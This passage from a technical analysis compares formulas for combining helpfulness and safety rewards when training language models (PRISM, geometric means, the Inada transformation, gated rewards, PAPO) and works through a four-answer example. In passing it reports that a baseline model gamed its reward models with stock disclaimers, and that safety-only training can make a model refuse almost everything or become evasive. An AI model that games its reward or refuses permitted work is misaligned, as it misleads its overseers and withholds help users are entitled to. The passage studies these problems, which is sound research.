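| HH-RLHF | 3.03 / 4.03 | 3.02 / 4.03 | 3.03 / 4.02 | 3.14 / 4.15 |
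| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.79 / 6.34 | 4.79 / 6.34 | 4.79 / 6.33 | 4.86 / 6.36 |

The sum and the product gave almost identical results. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's reward, because these scores weren't limited to values between 0 and 1. If the researchers multiplied them without rescaling them, the product would have behaved much like a sum. At a usefulness of 3.03 and a harmlessness of 3.49, an extra point of usefulness adds 3.49 to the product and an extra point of harmlessness adds 3.03. These weights are nearly equal, and group normalization removes their overall size. Multiplying unbounded scores can also rank a bad response above a better one. A response that scores −2 and −3 would earn 6, while one that scores 2 on both would earn 4.

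The models also trained on Alpaca prompts, which are mostly ordinary instructions, so helpfulness and safety may rarely have conflicted. The table has no row for the model before training, so readers can't tell how much any method changed it.

### PRISM

PRISM trains one policy for each reward and one extra policy, called the negative policy, on responses that do badly on at least one reward. All of them share a single network and differ only in a short learned prefix. For each new token, the system combines their outputs before sampling. With two rewards, the combined logit is

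a₁ · z₁ + a₂ · z₂ − c · z₋, where a₁ + a₂ − c = 1

Here z₁ and z₂ are the logits of the two reward-specific policies, and z₋ is the logit of the negative policy. Developers can change the weights after training. In the experiment with tool calls, which had a third reward for longer reasoning, the researchers set one weight to 0.55 and the other two to 0.25, with c = 0.05. Whichever reward had the largest weight improved.

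Despite the paper's title, this is closely related to mixing rewards. Adding logits multiplies the policies' probabilities, and each optimal policy contains an exponential of its own reward. According to the paper's own derivation, the combined policy is the one that would be optimal for

a₁ · r₁ + a₂ · r₂ − c · penalty

where the penalty is large if any reward is low. Without the penalty, this is a weighted sum, so a high score on one reward could make up for a low score on the other. The penalty works against that, but it had a modest effect in the tool-calling experiment. Removing the negative policy lowered strict accuracy from 36.20% to 34.75%.

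To train the negative policy, the researchers apply a sigmoid to each reward's normalized advantage and take the geometric mean of the results. They treat a response with a low geometric mean as one to avoid.

### Geometric means and floors

The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. It ranks responses in the same order as the product but spaces low rewards further apart. When helpfulness and safety are both 0.05, the product is 0.0025 and the geometric mean is 0.05. When the two scores are equal, the slope of the geometric mean with respect to each score is 1/2, so the incentive to improve doesn't fade at low scores as it does with the product.

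Gao and colleagues used a geometric mean to train their models for modifying drug molecules. They compared it with the arithmetic mean, which gave the poor results described in the discussion of weighted sums. In the table, "success" means improving the targeted properties while keeping the others stable, and "strict success" means that every property reaches a demanding threshold.

| Reward | Success (%) | Strict success (%) | Similarity to original |
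|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 33.7 | 14.4 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2 | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7 | 17.1 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean of sigmoid scores | 48.9 | 25.1 | 0.59 |

For the last row, they first passed each property through a sigmoid centered on its target value, with steepness adjusted to the property's scale. A property meant to stay the same went through two sigmoids, which together gave a high score only inside a tolerance band.

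The geometric mean is credited with enforcing balance, but it also handles differences in scale between the scores, which can distort an arithmetic mean. Doubling every value of one of two scores multiplies all their geometric means by √2, and group normalization cancels that factor. Part of the rise from 24.2% to 39.7% may come from this property rather than from the AND effect.

A geometric mean doesn't work for negative numbers, so it can't combine scores that GDPO has already normalized. For these, Gao and colleagues used a smooth version of the minimum:

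A = −log(e^(−A₁) + … + e^(−Aₙ))

The result depends mostly on the lowest score. In the earlier example with full compliance, a refusal and a careful partial answer, adding the normalized scores ranked the partial answer last. The smooth minimum ranks it first, at −0.83, compared with −1.23 for both compliance and the refusal. In the molecule experiment, replacing GDPO's sum with this formula raised the success rate from 9.5% to 37.3%, and adding the sigmoid step raised it to 47.0%.

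A single score of zero makes a geometric mean zero, just as it does a product. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a paper from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes a system that chooses and orders the products, videos and advertisements that shoppers see. For each objective, such as clicks, orders or sales, the researchers rescale the scores in a group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. To avoid zeros, they then raise every value below 0.0001 to 0.0001 before taking a weighted geometric mean.

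Without the floor, any list that came last in its group on one objective would earn 0, even if it was the best on all the others. With the floor, the size of the penalty depends on that objective's weight. If two objectives have equal weight, a list that is best on one and worst on the other earns √0.0001 = 0.01. If the objective it does worst on has a weight of only 0.2, it earns about 0.16.

The rescaling would work badly for helpfulness and safety. If every answer to a gardening question is safe, the one with the lowest safety score still gets the floor value, as if it were dangerous. A fixed scale such as OpenAI's avoids this because a perfectly safe answer scores 1 regardless of the other answers.

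In ByteDance's comparison, the geometric mean had the largest gains on orders and sales, but GDPO had the largest gain on clicks. The researchers scored each method's lists with their reward models and measured the gain over the existing system's lists. The geometric mean gained 8% on clicks, 31% on orders and 29% on sales. GDPO gained 15%, 25% and 11%, and ordinary GRPO gained 7%, 26% and 21%. The researchers chose the geometric mean for its results on orders and sales, but note that results varied too much from day to day to rank the methods with confidence.

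### The Inada transformation

The methods above need scores with a fixed lower limit or a rescaling step. Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead propose a curve that works on raw scores. They borrow it from economics, where the Inada conditions describe how satisfaction depends on consumption. For example, each additional piece of bread adds satisfaction, but less than the one before. The added satisfaction approaches zero as a person's supply of bread grows, and it increases without limit as the supply nears zero.

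A standard curve with these properties is the utility function with constant relative risk aversion:

U(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or log x if γ = 1

This function doesn't work for negative inputs, so the researchers use it only above a threshold τ and put a straight line below it. For a raw score r, the Inada reward transformation is

U(r − τ + 1), if r > τ

b · (r − τ), if r ≤ τ

The curve has three parameters. The threshold τ marks the lowest acceptable score. The penalty factor b sets how much each point below the threshold lowers the reward. The parameter γ controls how quickly gains above the threshold lose value. At γ = 0 they keep their full value, at γ = 1 the reward grows logarithmically, and at γ = 2 it can never exceed 1. The parts of the curve above and below the threshold both equal 0 there, so the reward doesn't jump at the threshold as it does in Llama 2's rule.

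Because the lower part is a straight line, the transformation doesn't satisfy the last Inada condition. A very low score gets a large penalty, but each further point lost adds the same penalty as the one before.

The researchers describe a full version, which transforms every score, and a partial version, which transforms only some. They report results only for partial versions. In their main experiment, they transformed the harmlessness score with τ = 0, b = 2 and γ = 1 and added the raw helpfulness score:

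R = r_h + log(r_s + 1), if r_s > 0

R = r_h + 2 · r_s, if r_s ≤ 0

| Raw harmlessness score | Transformed score |
|---|---|
| −3 | −6 |
| −1 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.39 |
| 9 | 2.30 |

Below the threshold, this formula is a weighted sum in which safety counts twice as much as helpfulness, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can still offset any loss of safety.

Transforming only the safety score can favor unsafe answers, because it shrinks the reward for being very safe and leaves the reward for being very helpful unchanged. In the three-response example, full compliance scored 5 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, the refusal scored −1 and 5, and the partial answer scored 1.5 on both. If these are the raw scores, transforming only safety gives full compliance 3.00, the partial answer 2.42 and the refusal 0.79. A plain sum would tie compliance with the refusal. Transforming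 both scores gives compliance and the refusal −0.21 each and the partial answer 1.83.

### How strong the evidence for the curve is

The researchers used Gemma 2B for both reward models and the policy, and trained the policy for 20,000 steps on prompts from the helpfulness data alone. The judge was a larger Gemma model.

The win rates given earlier, 75% for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness against a baseline trained on the plain sum, exclude ties. For harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties, so the new model won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

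The baseline was weak, as it had learned to raise its scores from both reward models with stock phrases. It ended an answer about hot dog toppings by wishing the user a great day and stating that it was not a doctor. The model trained with the transformation answered the same question by suggesting toppings. A curve that flattens at high harmlessness scores would reduce the reward for such disclaimers, so the transformation may help partly by limiting reward hacking.

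The researchers removed the extra penalty and the flattening separately to isolate each parameter's effect. The table gives win rates against the baseline, excluding ties, and the share of harmlessness comparisons that ended in ties.

| Version | Harmlessness wins (%) | Helpfulness wins (%) | Harmlessness ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts (b = 2, γ = 1) | 75 | 52 | 55 |
| No extra penalty (b = 1, γ = 1) | 88 | 7 | 82 |
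| No flattening (b = 2, γ = 0) | 65 | 60 | 52 |

Without the extra penalty, the model became evasive. It won only about 4% of the helpfulness comparisons, lost 51% and tied 45%. This is hard to explain from the formula, which in that version rewards safety less than the plain sum does. Without the flattening, the model still beat the baseline on both measures. Its average win rate, counting ties as half a win, was 58%, slightly higher than the 56.5% of the model trained with the full curve. The economic idea of diminishing returns therefore contributed little, and most of the benefit seems to come from doubling the penalty for low scores.

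Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the results vary erratically across the 24 combinations of settings the researchers tried for the harmlessness score. For example, raising the penalty factor from 2 to 3 without flattening lowered the harmlessness win rate on the validation prompts from 65% to 25%, although it should have made the model safer.

Their search also included runs with b = 1 and γ = 0, which serve as an accidental control. With these values the formula reduces to r − τ, which only shifts the score by a constant and leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so these runs should have matched the baseline. The table compares them with the chosen curve on the validation prompts, again excluding ties.

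| Change to the plain sum | Harmlessness wins (%) | Helpfulness wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen curve on harmlessness | 77 | 51 |
| Add 3 to helpfulness | 77 | 51 |
| Add 5 to helpfulness | 45 | 58 |
| Add 10 to harmlessness | 68 | 50 |
| Add 1 to harmlessness | 48 | 65 |
| Subtract 5 from harmlessness | 68 | 52 |

Adding 3 to every helpfulness score gave the same win rates as the chosen curve. On the separate test prompts, both had win rates of 75% and 52%. Either training runs with equivalent rewards differ this much by chance, or the constant affected training in a way the theory of the optimum doesn't cover, for example by making early estimates of future reward less accurate. Either way, the experiment can't show that the shape of the curve made the model less harmful. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge some sensitivity to the settings but don't discuss these runs. Repeating the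 baseline and the chosen curve several times with different random seeds would show whether their difference is real.

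## The rules applied to the same four responses

Suppose a model can answer a borderline request in four ways. The invented figures below give the chance that people would call each answer good on a property, meaning better than the reference response. The matching logits are in brackets.

| Answer | Helpful | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer (B) | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.80 (1.39) |
| Safe partial answer (P) | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.95 (2.94) |
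| Refusal (R) | 0.05 (−2.94) | 0.99 (4.60) |
| Very helpful but unsafe answer (U) | 0.999 (6.91) | 0.10 (−2.20) |

The next table shows the scores of all four responses under each rule. The raw sum, the normalized sum, the log-sigmoid sum and the Inada curves use the logits as centered scores. The product, Llama 2's rule and the conditioned sum use the probabilities. The caps from the Qwen report use the helpfulness logit, on the assumption that the guard model flags only U as unsafe.

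| Rule | B | P | R | U | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum, equal weights | 2.77 | 3.35 | 1.65 | 4.71 | U P B R |
| Sum after normalizing each score | −0.13 | 0.21 | −0.08 | 0.00 | P U R B |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.45 | −0.56 | −3.01 | −2.30 | B P U R |
| Product | 0.640 | 0.570 | 0.050 | 0.100 | B P U R |
| Llama 2, untagged prompt | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | B P U R |
| Llama 2, tagged prompt | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.10 | R P B U |
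| Safety, plus helpfulness if safety is at least 0.15 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.04 | 0.10 | B P R U |
| Qwen caps | 1.39 | 0.41 | −5 | −10 | B P R U |
| Inada curve on safety only | 2.26 | 1.78 | −1.22 | 2.51 | U B P R |
| Inada curve on both scores | 1.74 | 1.71 | −4.17 | −2.33 | B P U R |

The raw sum ranks the unsafe answer first because its helpfulness logit of 6.91 outweighs its low safety score. A third of that logit comes from the increase in helpfulness probability from 0.99 to 0.999, a difference people would hardly notice. At 0.99, the unsafe answer would total 2.40 and fall to third place.

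Normalizing each score across the four answers shrinks this advantage, and the partial answer moves into first place. But the balanced answer comes last because it is slightly below the group's average on both properties.

Applying the Inada curve to safety alone doubles the unsafe answer's penalty to −4.39. That answer's helpfulness score still counts in full, so it stays narrowly ahead of the balanced answer. A penalty factor of 2.2 instead of 2 would put the balanced answer ahead. Applying the curve to both scores drops the unsafe answer to third, because its helpfulness term falls from 6.91 to 2.07.

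### Why an AND can prefer the unsafe answer

The log-sigmoid sum and the product both rank the unsafe answer above the refusal. Each answer fails on one property, but the refusal fails by more, since it has a 5% chance of being helpful while the unsafe answer has a 10% chance of being safe. A logical AND treats both failures alike, so swapping the two properties in the formula would not change any reward.

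This flaw matters little when the model can produce better answers. If all four responses are equally likely initially, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy under the log-sigmoid sum gives the balanced answer 76% of the time and the partial answer 24%. But if the model only ever complies fully or refuses, as it might on a dangerous request, the optimal policy gives the unsafe answer about 1,100 times as often as the refusal.

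The refusal needs a helpfulness probability of only 0.101 to outscore the unsafe answer. Developers could reach that probability by lowering the helpfulness reference by 0.76 logits, or by giving credit for an explanation and safe alternatives, as OpenAI's helpfulness score does. Both options change what counts as a good answer and keep the formula symmetric.

On an untagged prompt, Llama 2's rule gives the same order for a different reason. It compares the unsafe answer's safety score, 0.10, with the refusal's helpfulness score, 0.05, although the two scores measure different things. On a tagged prompt, it compares only safety scores, so the refusal comes first and the unsafe answer last.

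### A slightly safer unsafe answer

If the unsafe answer's safety score rose from 0.10 to 0.16, people would judge the new version safer than the old one only 63% of the time. But on an untagged prompt, the new version would pass Llama 2's threshold, so its reward would be based on its helpfulness score of 0.999 instead of its safety score. That would move it from third place to first and raise its reward by 9.1 on the logit scale.

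The product rises only from 0.100 to 0.160, so the unsafe answer stays third. The conditioned sum also jumps, from 0.10 to 1.16, but it adds helpfulness to a low safety score instead of replacing that score. The unsafe answer therefore moves above the refusal but stays below the other two responses.

### When the safety model is wrong

The safety model can also score an answer too low, for example by giving the balanced answer 0.10 instead of 0.80. The table shows the effect of this mistake. Its second column gives the safety score above which each rule ranks the unsafe answer first, which shows how much error in that answer's favor the rule tolerates.

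| Rule | Unsafe answer first above | Balanced answer's reward | Balanced answer's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 0.03 | 2.77 → −0.81 | 3 → 4 |
| Sum after normalizing | 0.37 | −0.13 → −1.00 | 4 → 4 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | 0.64 | −0.45 → −2.53 | 1 → 3 |
| Product | 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.08 | 1 → 3 |
| Llama 2, untagged | 0.15 | 0.80 → 0.10 | 1 → tied 2 |
| Llama 2, tagged | 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.10 | 3 → tied 3 |
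| Conditioned sum | 0.60 | 1.60 → 0.10 | 1 → tied 3 |
| Inada, safety only | 0.09 | 2.26 → −3.01 | 2 → 4 |
| Inada, both | 0.46 | 1.74 → −3.52 | 1 → 3 |

The rewards have different units, but their effects on the optimal policy can be compared. At β = 1, the mistake reduces the balanced answer's probability relative to any other answer by a factor of 36 under the raw sum, 8 under the log-sigmoid sum and 1.8 under the product. The factor is 193 under either version of the Inada curve, which doubles low safety scores. Developers tune β separately for each rule, so these factors describe the formulas, not finished models.

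With normalization, an error in one answer's score also changes the other answers' totals. When the balanced answer is wrongly scored as unsafe, the unsafe answer becomes less of an outlier. Its total rises from 0.00 to 0.56 and it ranks first, although its own scores haven't changed.

Not every such mistake harms training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) finds that a response generally gains no probability during training if its reward is below the policy's initial average. Scoring a response too low is therefore usually harmless, unless it is the best response available.

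The balanced answer is that exception if the goal is to be good on both properties. With four equally likely answers, the error moves the balanced answer's log-sigmoid sum from above average to below average, and training shifts toward the partial answer. The loss is modest, with the chance of being good on both falling from 0.64 to 0.57. If the developer wanted the safest answer, the same error would usually do no harm.

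Shang and colleagues also prove that a mediocre response can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the starting model produces it more often than the best one. If the model here usually gave the partial answer, scoring that answer too low could help the model reach the balanced one sooner. Scoring an unsafe answer too high is more dangerous, because the policy can shift toward that answer or take longer to reach a better one. The proofs cover a simplified policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty.

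### When a prompt shifts every score

The next table shows the effect of the arbitrary offsets by adding 3 to all four helpfulness logits, then raising or lowering all four safety logits by 3. The reference levels stay the same.

| Rule | Original | Helpfulness +3 | Safety +3 | Safety −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | U P B R | same | same | same |
| Sum after normalizing | P U R B | same | same | same |
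| Llama 2, tagged | R P B U | same | same | same |
| Llama 2, untagged | B P U R | B P R U | U B P R | B P R U |
| Log-sigmoid sum, product | B P U R | P B R U | B U P R | P B R U |
| Inada, safety only | U B P R | same | same | P B R U |
| Inada, both | B P U R | P B R U | U B P R | P B R U |

The raw sum is among the rules whose rankings stay the same under every shift, but it puts the unsafe answer first, so a stable ranking doesn't make a rule safe. The other rules depend on where zero is, and in most of them, raising the safety scores by a constant helps the unsafe answer. Adding 3 points raises that answer's apparent chance of being safe from 0.10 to 0.69.

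Shifts of this size are plausible. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts' average scores accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on the HelpSteer2 dataset, but about 0% of the variation in human ratings of the same responses. If a safety model behaved like those reward models and its scores varied within each prompt as much as these four do, its prompt averages would have a standard deviation of 1.8 to 3.3 logits. Some of the variation between prompts may come from the responses, because much of it remained when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same instruction.

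A fixed threshold can therefore keep a different share of responses on new data. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one part of HelpSteer, an older dataset, kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

Centering removes such shifts if the same reward model scores the reference response. If developers predict the reference score instead, as Wang and colleagues did for helpfulness, an error in the prediction acts like a shift. OpenAI's product rule avoids arbitrary shifts because its safety score has a fixed scale.

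### Matching the rule to the aim

A developer who puts safety first needs a formula that treats the two scores differently. Llama 2's tagged rule does this, but it ranks the refusal above the partial answer even though safety rises only from 0.95 to 0.99. The Qwen caps and the conditioned sum rank the refusal above the unsafe answer but not first, as long as the unsafe answer fails the threshold.

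The gated reward of Li and colleagues needs no threshold if it uses graded scores. With safety s as the primary score and helpfulness h as the secondary one, their formula becomes

R = s · (1 + m · h) / (1 + m)

where m sets how much helpfulness matters. At m = 1, the partial answer gets 0.76, the balanced answer 0.72, the refusal 0.52 and the unsafe answer 0.10. This is arguably the most sensible safety-first order of the four.

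Li and colleagues designed the formula for yes-or-no rewards and tested it on mathematics and programming, not on safety. In one programming test, they rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct programs and for fast ones. The model solved 59.5% of the problems within four attempts when trained with the gate, 35.0% with the plain sum and 59.3% with a reward for correctness alone.

They choose the primary reward by training briefly on each reward separately and picking the one that changes the model least. For safety, it would be better to choose the primary reward directly, because training on safety alone can teach a model to refuse almost everything, which might count as a large change and make helpfulness the primary reward.

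Another safety-first method works on normalized scores. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, object that a hard gate ignores differences in the secondary score among responses that fail the primary test. Their method, PAPO, first normalizes both scores within the group. If the safety advantage A_s and the helpfulness advantage A_h have the same sign, it adds them as A_s + α · A_h. If they conflict, the result is

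A_s · (1 − tanh(α · |A_h| / |A_s|))

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1, so helpfulness can shrink the safety advantage but can't reverse its sign. At α = 1, the refusal gets 0.25, the partial answer 0.24, the balanced answer −0.13 and the unsafe answer −0.37.

PAPO guarantees only that an answer above the group's average safety ranks higher than one below it. The unsafe and balanced answers are both below average in safety, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, and at α = 2 the unsafe answer ranks higher, at −0.06 against −0.15. On harmless prompts, the guarantee can also make the ranking depend on noise in the safety scores. PAPO would prefer the gardening answer with a safety logit of 5.1 to the much more helpful one with a logit of 5.0.

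In tests on mathematics with a length limit, PAPO raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 53.4% to 59.9%, while GRPO and GDPO both lowered it to about 51%. The researchers also trained models that process images, with safety as the primary goal, and report that the answers became safer and stayed helpful. They compared these models with baselines that included the multimodal version of Safe RLHF, but they did not test the log-sigmoid sum or a product.

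If both properties matter equally, the log-sigmoid sum and the product fit best. Both rank the balanced answer first, and the unsafe answer would need a safety score of 0.64 to catch up with it. The log-sigmoid sum suits Bradley-Terry scores with reliable references, and the product suits scores on a fixed scale. Both rules need a helpfulness standard that a good refusal can meet when the model shouldn't fulfill the request.

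The weighted raw sum has a narrow useful range here, though it is the obvious choice for an adjustable balance. If the weights add up to 1, the unsafe answer ranks first until safety's weight reaches 0.56, the partial answer ranks first between 0.56 and 0.67, and the refusal ranks first above 0.67, so no weighting puts the balanced answer first.

Weights work better when applied after the log-sigmoid. Giving the safety term a weight of 2 squares the safety probability in the product. The partial answer then scores 0.542, the balanced answer 0.512, the refusal 0.049 and the unsafe answer 0.010. The refusal would rank first only if the safety weight reached about 60.

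Varying m in the gated formula gives a similar range of choices. At m = 0, the formula scores only safety, and the refusal ranks first. The partial answer ranks first when m is between about 0.08 and 2.1, and the balanced answer ranks first above that. The refusal stays ahead of the unsafe answer until m reaches about 18. As m grows further, the formula approaches the plain product.
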